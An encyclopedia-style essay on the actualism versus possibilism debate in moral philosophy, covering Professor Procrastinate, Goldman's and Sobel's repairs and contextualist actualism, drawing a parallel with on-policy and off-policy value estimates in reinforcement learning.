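# Actualism and Possibilism: Planning Around What One Will Do or What One Could Do

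## Two ways to value a first step

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in moral philosophy about how an agent's later conduct bears on what the agent ought to do now. Many choices are the first step in a longer course of action. Suppose someone is asked to teach a summer course that will benefit the students only if it goes well, and this person could teach it well but would in fact teach it badly. Actualists count the bad teaching that would follow as a reason to turn the course down. Possibilists hold that the person ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts the person could carry out, and ought then to teach well.

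The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), where Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen define both views. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do something exactly when the agent can do it and it is part of the best plan the agent can perform from then until the last moment of acting. (A plan is a series of acts over time, which philosophers often call an "act-set".) Actualists hold that an agent ought to do something exactly when the agent can do it and what would happen if the agent did it is better than what would happen if the agent did anything else instead. Timmerman and Cohen warn that this definition of actualism is rough, but it is enough to show how the two views differ.

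There is a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act. How good an action is depends on what follows it. On-policy methods value an action by what the learner actually does afterward, including its lapses. Off-policy methods can value it as if the learner would act in the best way from then on, even when it behaves differently.

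(Metaphysicians also use the words "actualism" and "possibilism", for a dispute over whether merely possible things exist alongside actual ones, which has its own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) and shares nothing with this one except the names.)

### A task worth 10, 6 or 0

A clinic asks an agent to translate a leaflet. If the agent accepts and finishes, the patients get a good translation, which is worth 10. If the agent declines, the clinic finds a less skilled translator, and the outcome is worth 6. If the agent accepts and never finishes, the patients get nothing, which is worth 0. The agent is able to finish but would not do so if it accepted.

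What is accepting worth? It depends on which continuation one attaches to it.

| First step | Value with the best continuation | Value with the continuation that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 6 | 6 |
| Better first step | Accept | Decline |

The two views recommend different first steps even though the facts about the task and the agent are the same. Both rank accepting and finishing as the best whole plan, but they disagree about how much of that plan's value of 10 should count toward accepting alone.

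According to the summary of the debate on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, cases of this kind have three features. The agent can do the thing well, do it badly or leave it alone. Doing it well is best, leaving it alone is second best and doing it badly is worst. Finally, the agent would in fact do it badly if they did it at all. Any numbers in the same order as 10, 6 and 0 would produce the flip.

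Philosophers came across this structure while arguing about logic. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda claimed that utilitarianism contradicts itself. Suppose that one ought to do an act if and only if it brings about more good than any alternative, and that doing A and B together is the best option. Then one ought to do both, and therefore each. But this requires A to do more good than B, and B to do more good than A. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal replied by assigning each act a time and comparing it only with other acts at that time.

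Harold Zellner found a flaw in this answer, which Timmerman and Cohen describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tom's best plan is to commute to campus and teach his class. His second-best option is to lend his car to a couple for an evening out. But if he commuted, he would skip the class, which is the worst he could do. Commuting is therefore part of Tom's best plan but would lead to his worst outcome, and attaching times to the acts doesn't change that.

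### The same choice as a learning problem

We need a few terms to restate the choice for a learning program. A *state* is the agent's situation, described in enough detail that knowing more of the past would not help predict what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*, r, and enters a new state. The *discount*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes how an agent behaves, which need not be the best way to behave.

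An *action value* is the total discounted reward to expect from taking an action and then following a stated policy. Write s and a for the present state and action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones. If the agent goes on by its policy π, the value is

Q^π(s,a) = r + γ E[Q^π(s′,a′)], where π supplies a′.

If the agent goes on in the best possible way, the value is

Q∗(s,a) = r + γ E[max Q∗(s′,a′)], where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

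E is the average over random outcomes. Each equation defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next, until the task ends and no more value is added.

The leaflet needs two states, "offered" and "accepted", plus an end. Declining brings a reward of 6 and ends the matter. Accepting brings 0 for the moment and leads to "accepted", where finishing brings 10 and giving up brings 0. Set γ to 1, so that waiting costs nothing, and let π be the policy of an agent who always gives up. Then Q^π(offered, accept) = 0 + 0 = 0, while Q∗(offered, accept) = 0 + max(10, 0) = 10. Declining is worth 6 either way. This is the table again. (The discount could confuse matters. With γ below 0.6 even a perfectly reliable agent would do better to decline, simply because the 10 arrives a step late. That is impatience, a separate issue.)

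Q^π never exceeds Q∗, and the two are equal for a given action when the policy picks a best continuation in every state the agent might reach after it. If the agent would finish after accepting, both equations value accepting at 10. When the values differ, they can still favour the same action. If the agent would finish with probability p, accepting is worth 10p under the agent's own policy, which exceeds the alternative's 6 whenever p is above 0.6. At p = 0.8, the two values of accepting are 8 and 10, so both favour accepting.

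The gap also lasts only as long as something keeps the agent's later choice bad. In the state "accepted", finishing is worth 10 and giving up 0 on either equation, so an agent free to revise its policy there would switch to finishing, and the value of accepting would rise to 10. In the philosophers' cases the obstacle is usually a flaw of character, though Timmerman and Cohen note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it could also be ignorance, clumsiness or a failure to understand the later act. In a learning program it is often exploration, the random actions a learner takes to find out what they lead to. According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, the on-policy algorithm SARSA learns the value of what the agent is doing, including exploration, while the off-policy algorithm Q-learning learns the value of the best policy.

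The equation for Q∗ averages over what the world is likely to do next, but takes the maximum over what the agent could do next, however unlikely the agent is to choose the best action. Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, objects to possibilism for the same kind of asymmetry. If Smith's helpful act would go wrong because Jones would not do the next part, a possibilist counts that against the act, but ignores the failure if Smith is the one who would not do the next part. Woodard calls the difference gratuitous. Michael Zimmerman, defending possibilism against a related complaint, replied that what matters is what one can control. The reply seems to fit here too, since Smith controls Smith's later acts and not Jones's. It is easier to accept for a program than for a person, because designers can switch exploration off when training ends and have the program take the actions it rates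 highest, which nobody can do to Smith.

### What one would do and what one could do

The 0 in the table is based on the claim that if the agent accepted, the agent would not finish. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals of freedom. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman define them as true statements about what an agent would freely do later if the agent were in certain circumstances earlier. The word "freely" matters because both sides would agree that accepting is pointless if someone were going to steal the leaflet.

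In Cohen and Timmerman's own example, Alice is deciding whether to attend an ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober is worth +20, declining and doing some research +15, and going and drinking −20. If Alice went, she would drink, and a decision today to stay sober would not last. More is at stake than in the leaflet example. If Alice's sobriety were a matter of chance, it would have to be more than 87.5% likely for going to have a higher average value than declining.

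Adding a detail to the "if" clause of a conditional like these can turn it from true to false. Perhaps the agent would not finish if they accepted the leaflet, but would finish by Friday if they also gave a friend £100 to keep until the work was done. For this reason, only conditionals that fully describe the circumstances count. Philosophers in this debate also write as if there were always a fact about what an agent *would* do, and not merely about what the agent might do. They do so mostly to keep the examples simple, and the dispute does not depend on it. If there is instead a probability *p* that the agent would finish, the value of 0 becomes an expected value of 10*p*.

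The other assumption is that the agent could do otherwise. Without it, there would be no 10 to argue over. But "could" has at least two senses, which the philosopher Holly Goldman (later Holly Smith) distinguished in the 1970s. In one sense, an agent can carry out a plan if each act will be within the agent's power when its time comes, provided the agent has done the earlier ones. In the other, an agent can now do a later act only if wanting now to do it would lead the agent to do it.

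A case on PhilPapers shows how the two senses of "can" differ. Gifre could eat one cookie and put the bag away if he decided to after the first cookie. But he will not decide to, and no resolution he makes beforehand would stop him from eating more once he has tasted one. Stopping at one cookie is therefore in his power step by step, but he cannot now ensure that he will stop. Possibilists take the step-by-step sense to fix an agent's options, and most actualists take something close to the other sense. As Timmerman and Cohen stress in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two camps can agree on every fact about what Gifre can do in either sense and still disagree about which sense matters morally.

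"I would not finish" is true because of how the agent would choose, and the agent has the power to make it false, so it is not an obstacle like a broken leg. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper made famous the example of a professor who would accept a review and never write it. In a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they point out that if the professor did accept and write, it would be false that he would not write if he accepted.

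### A duty and an estimate

The two fields are similar in structure, but the philosophers ask what an agent ought to do, while the algorithms estimate values. Q^π and Q∗ measure different things, so both can be correct about the same action at the same moment. Accepting the leaflet is worth 0 to someone who will give up and 10 to someone who will go on perfectly, and a programmer can compute both values without contradiction. An actualist and a possibilist, however, give opposite answers to the same question about what the agent ought to do. Further observation of the agent would not settle their disagreement because, as Woodard points out, they already agree that the agent could follow through and would not. They disagree about which of these facts determines the obligation.

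A learner's numbers are also estimates, which experience can correct. Most of the philosophical debate concerns objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including any the agent does not know. The learner's estimates are based only on the rewards it has seen, so they are closer to what philosophers call subjective obligation, which depends on the agent's beliefs or evidence.

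In a passage that appears in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter separate evaluating options from choosing which options to compare. Their actualism is a view about evaluation, on which an option is worth what would happen if the agent took it. "Accept" is then worth 0, but "accept and finish", taken as one option, is worth 10, since an agent who did that would have finished. Reinforcement learning in its basic form avoids the question of which options to compare by comparing single actions, one state at a time.

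The comparison is still useful, because the puzzle arises even without morality. Woodard changes the example so that only Smith's own interests are at stake. Smith could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, which would be best for him, but if he bought the ticket he would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that he would not board has no bearing on whether he should buy the ticket. A possibilist can answer that Smith ought to buy the ticket and board, and that he should keep his money only *given* that he will not board. This version of the philosophers' problem is the closest to the one a reinforcement learner faces, because it involves only Smith's gains and losses and no duty to others.

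## Professor Procrastinate: whether to accept a task one will not finish

When other people depend on what one does later, one's own benefit is not the only consideration. The example philosophers use most often comes from a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper for an upcoming job talk, the lecture a university department uses to judge an applicant. If she agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else, gets mediocre comments and receives a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, the student gets no offer. She could review the paper, and nobody would stop her, but if she agreed, she would not do it.

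Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, since agreeing is part of the best plan open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining will in fact lead to a second-rate offer and agreeing will lead to none. Both sides think that if she agrees, she ought to write the review. They disagree only about what she ought to tell the student today.

Goldman (1976) described similar cases two years earlier in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*. In one, she considers volunteering to run her department's placement service. If she worked hard, she would find respectable positions for all the graduate students, but she is lazy and would fail to place most of them. If she doesn't volunteer, someone competent will do the job. In another, she is choosing a birthday present for her sister, who would enjoy a record more than a book. But if Goldman bought the record, she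 would like it so much that she would keep it and have no money left for another present. Goldman thinks she ought to buy the book.

Cases like this don't require the agent to be lazy or selfish. Goldman's main example is Jones, a faculty member who can go to the office or stay at home. The best thing she could do at the office is attend a meeting and vote for a language requirement that the college ought to have. But nobody has told her about the vote, so she would talk to a student instead, wrongly conclude that he was faking psychological problems, and discourage him from seeking help. He would later have a breakdown. If she stayed at home, she would prepare her lectures. Goldman concludes that Jones ought to stay at home, though Jones has no way of knowing this. Possibilists often object that actualism excuses people because of their bad character, but that objection doesn't apply to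 Jones because her case doesn't involve bad character.

### The first possibilists

The two verdicts grew out of Castañeda's puzzle about utilitarianism. In Westphal's illustration, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher named Tom is in a warm classroom. He ought to open the window for air and shut the door to keep out noise from the hallway. Since he ought to do both, he ought to do each. But if utilitarians say that one ought to do only what does more good than any alternative, then opening the window and shutting the door must each do more good than the other, which is impossible.

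Lars Bergström replied that these two acts are not alternatives, because Tom can do both. He had argued in a 1966 book, before Castañeda's article, that two acts are alternatives in the morally relevant sense only if they exclude each other. This removes the contradiction as Castañeda stated it, but it doesn't settle which acts count as alternatives, and the two argued about that for years. Part of the difficulty is that "open the window" covers more than one thing Tom could do. He could open it and either shut the door or leave it open, with different results. Philosophers still discuss the problem. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Johan Gustafsson (2024) describes a typical response, which is to apply the utilitarian test only to acts specified as fully as possible and to compare them only with one another.

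Prawitz and Westphal, who assigned each act a time, also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to a plan that would do the most good. The encyclopedia describes their papers as perhaps the earliest defences of possibilism. They thought this view was compatible with the utilitarian idea that each act, at its own time, does more good than its alternatives. Zellner's 1972 counterexample, in which a teacher would commute to campus and then skip class, showed that the two ideas can conflict.

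At least one of these claims has to be given up. Castañeda wanted to keep the claim that one ought to do whatever does the most good, but drop the claim that one ought to do *only* that. Zellner rejected the utilitarian principle. Possibilists and actualists later divided in the same way, with possibilists judging an act by the plan it belongs to and actualists judging it by what would happen if the agent did it.

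### The best plan for the rest of one's life

Possibilists directly judge only *maximal* plans, which run until the last moment at which the agent can act. Every smaller act derives its status from these plans. The encyclopedia's exact definition also distinguishes the time t at which the agent has the duty from the time t′ of the act.

Goldman uses another procrastinator to explain why two times are needed. A teacher has promised her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday and arrives in class without one. If people ought to do only what they can do, then on Wednesday it is false that she ought to hand out the list, because she no longer can. But she has clearly done something wrong. Goldman answers that on Tuesday night, when she could still have prepared the list, it was true that she ought to hand it out on Wednesday. A duty can lapse once it can no longer be fulfilled, and her wrong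 lies in having let that happen. Similarly, if Procrastinate declines and the student finds another reader, possibilists say that before she answered, she ought to have agreed and reviewed the paper. They needn't say that she still ought to review it.

The definition also needs a rule for ties. Suppose Procrastinate could review the paper equally well on Monday or on Tuesday. Two plans then tie for best, and it would be odd to conclude that she has no duty to review the paper because neither is uniquely best. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, say that when several plans tie for best, an agent ought to do whatever all of them include. So Procrastinate ought to agree and ought to write the review, but she may pick the day. Goldman adds the same rule in a footnote.

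Goldman formulated a version of possibilism in order to reject it, though she granted that it has great intuitive appeal. Her version ranks whole plans, and she had a good reason for this. A simpler principle would compare each future act only with the alternatives Jones would have when the time came. At the meeting, voting for the language requirement is better than voting against it. In the conversation with the student, encouraging him is better than discouraging him. The simpler principle would therefore require Jones to do both, even though the meeting and the conversation take place at the same hour in different rooms. Ranking whole plans avoids this problem because no plan contains both acts.

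Fred Feldman's 1986 version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A world is *accessible* to an agent at a time if the agent can still act so that it comes about. On this version, an agent ought to bring about p if and only if p occurs in some accessible world and in every accessible world at least as good as that one. The best accessible worlds for Procrastinate are ones in which she agrees and reviews the paper, and no accessible world in which she declines is as good, so she ought to agree.

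Michael Zimmerman developed Feldman's idea further. In 1996 he ranked worlds by what he called deontic value instead of intrinsic value, so that someone who rejects impartial consequentialism (the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters, with everyone counted equally) can still be a possibilist. In 2006 he gave a version that uses expected value, which allows for uncertainty, such as about whether Procrastinate's comments would help the student.

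In 1978, Patricia Greenspan became one of the first to defend possibilism after Goldman's paper. She did not formally define the view, but defended it by attacking the actualist principle with which Goldman had replaced it. Nobody yet used the names "actualism" and "possibilism". Carlson (1995), in *Actualism and Possibilism*, notes that neither word appears in Goldman's early paper or in Greenspan's.

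### From both to each

Castañeda's puzzle relied on a principle that most people would accept without noticing it: whoever ought to do A and B ought to do A, and ought to do B. Logicians write it as

O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B),

where O stands for "it ought to be that", and say that "ought" distributes over "and". If Tom ought to open the window and shut the door, it would be strange to add that he has no duty to open the window.

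Possibilism implies this principle. On Feldman's version, if Procrastinate ought to agree and review, then there is an accessible world w in which she does both, and she also does both in every accessible world at least as good as w. She therefore agrees in w and in all of those worlds, so she ought to agree. The same argument works for anything that her agreeing and reviewing logically entails, which gives a more general rule, the *inheritance principle*: if one ought to do A, and doing A entails doing B, then one ought to do B.

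Cohen and Timmerman describe Procrastinate's duty to agree as dependent on her single basic duty, which is to carry out the best plan for the rest of her life. It is not a separate duty based on what agreeing alone would achieve, which in her case is nothing good.

Simple forms of actualism break the inheritance principle, which says that if one ought to do two things together, one ought to do each of them. They imply that Professor Procrastinate ought to agree and review, because the outcome would be better than if she didn't, but also that she ought to decline. Shyam Nair (2023), in an abstract on PhilArchive, says that theories of this kind differ most sharply from their competitors over this principle. One can also reject it without being an actualist. On a view of Carlson's that the encyclopedia sets beside possibilism, the best plan can be a duty while its parts have no moral status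 of their own. Procrastinate would then have a duty to agree and review, but no duty simply to agree.

Woodard thinks the logic of "ought" should count for very little. He compares it with the logic of belief, which is no good if it distorts what people have evidence for. Similarly, a logic of "ought" should not distort what people have reason to do, so we should work out the reasons first and fit the logic to them. This seems right as far as it goes, but the principle has practical as well as logical advantages. Someone who tells Procrastinate that she ought to agree and review, and also that she ought not to agree, has given her two instructions that she can't follow together. Possibilists never do this.

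### When doing one's duty leads to the worst outcome

The main objection to possibilism is that taking the first step it requires may bring about the worst available result. Possibilists say Procrastinate ought to agree, but if she does, the student gets no job offer.

One might accept that, since the student will probably recover, so critics describe cases with worse outcomes. In the encyclopedia's harsher version, the student who gets no offer commits suicide. In Timmerman and Cohen's *Moral Obligations*, Evil Professor Smith could review a student's paper and help to get it published in a leading journal. If he declined, he would plagiarise the paper and talk the student into quitting philosophy so that nobody found out. If he agreed, he would plagiarise the paper and murder the student. Possibilists must say that Smith ought to agree. Their verdict stays the same however bad the lapse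 would be. In the translation example, accepting and never finishing was worth 0. If it were worth −1,000, the best plan would still be to accept and finish.

Woodard makes this look stranger by comparing possibilists with rule consequentialists, who think people ought to follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them, even when others won't. Rule consequentialists disregard other people's likely failures much as possibilists disregard the agent's own. But unlike possibilists, nearly all rule consequentialists let a person break a rule when following it while others break it would lead to disaster.

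Woodard also gives possibilists a reply, which he calls a good one. They can accept that it matters that Procrastinate would not write the review. If she agrees and doesn't write it, she has done something wrong, because she ought to have written the review, and ought to have both agreed and written it, and she did neither. Her failure counts against her when she fails to write the review, but it doesn't follow that it also counts against agreeing.

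Greenspan and Zimmerman go further and distinguish unconditional from conditional duties. An unconditional duty comes from ranking all the plans an agent can carry out, while a conditional duty comes from ranking only those in which some condition holds. Procrastinate has two plans in which she does not write the review, agreeing and declining, and declining is better. So *given that she won't write it*, she ought to decline. This is compatible with her unconditional duty to agree, because the two duties come from ranking different sets of plans.

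We often talk this way. Suppose someone has promised to drive a friend home from a party. She ought to bring the car and stay sober, but given that she is going to drink, she ought to leave the car at home. Her drinking doesn't cancel the promise, and she can't escape the duty to drive by announcing that she plans to drink, because whether she drinks is up to her.

The reply explains why declining looks right without excusing Procrastinate, who remains at fault for not doing what she could have done. Cohen and Timmerman concede that it makes possibilism more palatable. But they think a tension remains for consequentialists, who want people to bring about the best outcome they can over time and also want each act to bring about the best outcome. When the agent will lapse, possibilists can satisfy only the first aim.

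There is also a practical problem, because Procrastinate has to send the student one answer but has heard two true statements about what to send. If possibilists tell her to act on the unconditional one, the student ends up with nothing. If they tell her to act on the conditional one, she should do what actualists recommended all along, and the unconditional duty becomes only a standard for judging her. Timmerman and Cohen accept something close to this second option. Their short popular article *Actualism and possibilism* gives their simplest statement of it, which is that a person like Procrastinate *morally* ought to accept and *practically* ought to decline, where the practical "ought" is for minimizing wrongdoing in light of one's own failings. A possibilist could agree with nearly all of that and still call the moral "ought" the real one.

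### What a friend would advise

Goldman also appeals to how people advise one another. She writes that anyone who knew how lazy she was would tell her not to volunteer as placement officer. You might likewise warn a politically radical friend against a job at a certain university because you knew the social climate there would turn the friend into a conservative elitist. Goldman says that if you were considering the job yourself, it would be irresponsible to ignore the same sort of fact about your own character.

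Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend who knows her well what to do. It seems the friend ought to tell her to decline. If that is the right advice, then surely she ought to decline.

Feldman and Carlson deny that the last step follows. The friend, like everyone else, ought to do the best he can, and nothing he says will get the review written. The best he can do is get Procrastinate to decline, so that the student finds another reader. So he ought to tell her that she ought to decline, even though this is false. Feldman supports the point with the example of an ornery child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We shouldn't tell him to turn right, but he still ought to. In Carlson's example, a madman will kill ten people unless an adviser recommends a wrong act. The adviser is right to recommend it, but the act is still wrong.

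These examples show that the best thing to say is not always true, but they are not much like Procrastinate's case. The child does the opposite of what is asked, and the madman cares only about which words the adviser says. Procrastinate would follow her friend's advice, and the advice is good because of what would happen if she did. Carlson himself treats contrary listeners and outside threats as special exceptions to the link between right advice and right action. An actualist could accept both exceptions and say that the link holds in ordinary cases like this one.

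Possibilists have a better answer. The friend can tell her, "You ought to agree and write the review. But given that you won't write it, you ought to decline." If possibilism is right, all of this is true, and it gets the student a second-rate offer. The advice objection then adds little to the earlier objection about conditional duties.

It doesn't address Goldman's remark about taking the same job oneself. The friend can treat Procrastinate's laziness as a fact about the world because he can't change it. But when Procrastinate deliberates, "you won't write it" is about a choice she will make herself. Whether she may treat that choice as settled depends on how much control she has over it now, and the example is usually told without specifying this.

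### The unused plane ticket

Woodard describes a case in which only the agent's own interests are at stake. A traveller could board a plane but would not do so if he bought the ticket. In the encyclopedia's retelling, he has a mild fear of flying. It seems obvious that such a traveller should keep his money. If his later conduct affects what is prudent, Woodard asks, why should such conduct not also affect what is morally right?

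Goldman had made a similar argument with a more realistic case. A doctor advises a woman to use a diaphragm instead of the Pill. She knows that the diaphragm is medically preferable, but she also knows that she is impulsive and will sometimes not bother to use it, and it is important that she not get pregnant. So she chooses the Pill, which Goldman considers rational. Goldman then changes the woman's reason for avoiding pregnancy to the fact that a child would suffer from a severe genetic deformity. The choice is now a moral one, since it concerns someone other than the woman, but her reasoning looks just as good. It would be odd if planning around her impulsiveness were sensible for her own sake but wrong for the sake of a child.

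Zimmerman replies that possibilists see no difference between the two kinds of case, because what matters in both is what the agent can control. Suppose that if Smith doesn't board, his friend Fred will be deeply disappointed. Smith has exactly as much control over buying the ticket and boarding as he did when only his own interests were at stake. So in both cases he ought to buy the ticket and board, and therefore ought to buy the ticket.

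This disposes of the charge that possibilists treat morality and prudence differently, but it does so by accepting the conclusion Woodard found hard to believe, that Smith ought, for his own good, to buy a ticket he will throw away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism, though it also reports that judgments about prudence are less uniform than Woodard suggests. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who worked on rational choice, asked whether it can be rational to settle for a worse course of action now because of what will seem attractive later. After the discussion that followed, intuitions were at least mixed.

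Zimmerman could also appeal to the distinction between conditional and unconditional duties, but it helps him less here than in the Procrastinate case. Even if Procrastinate declines, the student has a complaint against her because she could have helped and didn't, and her unconditional duty explains why. When Smith stays at home with his money, nobody has a complaint except perhaps Smith, so it's hard to see what the unconditional "ought" adds once he has made the sensible choice.

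Goldman would also reject Zimmerman's starting point. She argues that deciding now to do something next week does not make it happen, since one may always change one's mind. She concludes that one's control over one's own later acts is no more direct than one's control over other people's acts.

### How bad the lapse would be

So far each camp has treated one sort of fact as decisive. Woodard thinks this is only because philosophers framed the debate as one about duties, and he suggests asking instead what reasons an agent has. Some reasons to do an act depend on what the agent would go on to do. Others, if they exist, depend on the best that the agent could go on to do, and they favor the act as part of a good pattern, whether or not the agent would complete the pattern. Procrastinate might have a reason of the first kind to decline, because the student would get no offer if she agreed,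 and a reason of the second kind to agree, because agreeing and reviewing is the best thing she could do for the student.

Woodard calls reasons of the second kind exotic and is not sure they exist. But someone who believes in them doesn't have to say that they always outweigh other reasons. This view would allow an exception for disasters, which possibilists lack, while still giving Procrastinate some reason to agree. However, it would give up the inference from having most reason to do both of two things to having most reason to do each, since Procrastinate may have most reason to agree and review and also most reason not to agree.

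Daniel Immerman (2020) makes a proposal that fits well with Woodard's and is more recent than the encyclopedia entry, whose text has not changed since May 2019. In an abstract on PhilArchive, he says that the usual story about Procrastinate leaves out how good or bad the options are, which is what we most need to know. According to his paper's title, the answer depends on how bad the future misbehaviour will be. Suppose that agreeing and reviewing is worth 10, and agreeing and not reviewing is worth 0. If declining is worth 9, possibilists still say that Procrastinate ought to agree, for the sake of one extra point that the student will never get. If declining is worth 0.1, actualists still say that she ought to decline, which releases her from a duty worth 10 to save a tenth of a point. Both verdicts are unattractive in these extreme cases. The standard case specifies only the order of the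 outcomes, which may not be enough to settle what she ought to do.

Peter Graham defended possibilism outright in a 2019 paper on sacrifices that are permitted but not required. *Actualism, Evaluation and Prerogatives* (2019), a blog post on the paper, describes its central case. An agent can save two out of three people without sacrificing anything, but knows that, after saving two, they would choose to save the third as well and lose a leg doing so. Graham thinks actualists must treat this as a choice between losing a leg to save all three and letting all three die. Morality doesn't require anyone to give up a leg, so actualists would have to permit the agent to let all three die, which is absurd when the agent could have saved two without any sacrifice.

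An actualist might answer that saving the first two does not require losing the leg. The agent could save them and stop there, and would lose the leg only by choosing to go on. This seems correct, but it relies on what the agent could do later and would not do, and actualists wanted to leave out that sort of fact when they told Procrastinate to decline.

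## Killing one person because one would otherwise kill ten

If a murderer kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. If he kills nobody today, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow. He could kill nobody on either day, but he would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this case as an objection to actualism. Actualists must say that he ought to kill someone today because one death is better than ten, while possibilists say that he ought to kill nobody today.

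This case has the same structure as Professor Procrastinate's, with killing one person in place of declining the review. But advising the murderer to kill one person sounds monstrous, while advising the professor to decline sounds like common sense. How much of the advice to kill an actualist must accept depends partly on the version of actualism. Philosophers devised the main versions to solve a problem about consistency, which arises in much less extreme cases.

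### Duties that cannot all be met

The simplest version, which Goldman states only to reject it, compares a future act only with the other acts the agent could do instead when the time came. The agent ought to do the act if what would follow it is better than what would follow any of the others. Goldman's example of Jones, the faculty member who would harm a student if she went to the office, shows the problem with this version. Jones has three choices in a row.

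| First step | Second step | Third step she would take | Third step she could take instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | Attend the faculty meeting | Vote for the language requirement | Vote against it |
| Go to the office | Talk to the student | Discourage him from seeking help | Encourage him |
| Stay at home | Do research for her lectures | Write her lecture notes | Fix lunch |
| Stay at home | Wash the laundry | Hang it on the line | Put it in the dryer |

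At the office she would talk to the student, and at home she would do research. When applied to the second step, the simple version implies that she ought to attend the meeting, which is better than talking to the student because she would go on to vote for the requirement. It also implies that she ought to do research, which is better than washing the laundry, but she can't do both.

Comparing all four second steps with one another doesn't help. Attending the meeting would be the best of them, so Jones would have a duty to attend. But staying at home would still be the better first step, because if she went to the office she would talk to the student. So she would also have a duty to stay at home, even though the meeting is on campus.

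### One step at a time

Goldman's repair is to take the steps in order. We first consider the acts Jones can do right now and pick the one that would lead to the best series of acts. We then consider only what she could do next if she had done that, and pick again in the same way. So Jones ought to stay at home, then do research, then write her notes. As of now, every act on the office side of the tree is wrong. This includes the vote, because it could only come after a wrong first step.

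These duties can change over time. Before Jones goes to the office, it is wrong for her to attend the meeting. If she goes anyway, she ought from then on to attend, because attending would lead to a better outcome than talking with the student would.

Goldman also uses this feature to defend the appealing principle that if one ought to do something, one ought to do whatever is causally necessary for it. In the standard counterexample, a robber, Smith, ought to return Brown's money. He can't return it unless he has first robbed Brown, so the principle seems to imply that he ought to rob him. On Goldman's view, it is false before the robbery that Smith ought to return the money, because he could return it only after acting wrongly. The duty to return it begins after the robbery, when it can no longer require him to rob Brown.

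Jones's policy π, in the notation of the learning problem, is what she would do in each situation. Goldman's rule is to take the action with the highest Q^π in the present state, then do the same in the next state. The first choice depends on what Jones would do afterwards, even when the rule will later require something better of her. Suppose that at home she would do laundry instead of research, but that doing laundry is still far better than harming the student. The rule values staying at home on the assumption that she will do laundry, but once she is home, it prescribes research.

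Some people find this incoherent. They argue that if what Jones will do at home is inevitable, there is no point in asking what she ought to do there, and if it isn't, we shouldn't count on it when judging her first step. Goldman replies that we do the same thing with two people all the time. Suppose Green and White are driving toward a collision, and White will swerve to the right. We treat the swerve as fixed when we ask what Green ought to do, but as one of several options when we ask what White ought to do. This shows that the procedure is coherent, but not that Jones, who controls her own next act, may treat it as Green treats White's.

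Jordan Howard Sobel published a different repair in the same year that starts from whole lives instead of single steps. A *life* here is a maximal plan. Sobel calls a life *securable* if the agent can immediately do some act after which the rest of that life would follow. The act must be fully specific and too brief for the agent to break off once it has begun. On this view, an agent ought to do what belongs to the best securable life.

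Jones's tree contains eight courses of action, but she can secure only two of them. If she sets off for the office, she will discourage the student, and if she stays at home, she will write her notes. No act available to her now would lead to the vote, so the course that includes it is excluded before her options are compared. The murderer can likewise secure a life with one killing or a life with ten. He could take each step of a life with no killings, but nothing he does today would lead to that life.

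### Duties relative to a set of options

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, accept that an agent can have duties that she cannot all meet, and deny that this is a defect. On their view, a duty is always relative to a set of options. If the options are the things Jones can do immediately, she ought to stay at home. If they are the whole courses of action open to her, she ought to go to the office, attend the meeting and vote, because doing all of that would have the best outcome. They object to conflicting duties only when the duties come from the same set of options. The encyclopedia calls this view *contextualist actualism*.

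They also hold that an ethical theory must not make it impossible for people to do everything they ought to do, and they think their view passes this test. Suppose the murderer kills nobody today or tomorrow. Then it is false that he would have killed ten people tomorrow if he had spared everyone today, so it is also false that he ought to have killed today, and he has met every duty he had. The duty to kill exists only because he is not going to do what he ought to do over the two days as a whole.

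This gives the views the following verdicts on the murderer.

| View | Ought he to kill one person today? | Ought he to kill nobody on either day? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | No | Yes |
| Goldman's step-by-step version | Yes | No |
| Sobel's securable lives | Yes | No |
| Contextualist actualism | Yes | Yes |

The last row is less harsh than the two above it, because the murderer who kills today at least violates a duty by doing so. But the argument that he can meet all his duties requires a definite fact about what he would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* points out that the argument fails when a lapse is only very likely. Suppose Procrastinate agrees to write the review and does write it. If the overwhelming likelihood that he wouldn't was enough to give him a duty to decline, he has violated that duty even though he did something very good. The post's solution is to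 drop duties to perform whole series of acts, on the ground that reasons can guide a person only in the act at hand. Agreeing and writing would then be desirable, but not something he ought to do. That restores consistency, but the murderer would lose the duty whose violation made contextualist actualism seem milder than its rivals.

Uncertain cases may also be the norm. *Probabilism* (2023) proposes an "open future" solution to the actualism-possibilism debate that does not rely on settled facts about what people would freely do.

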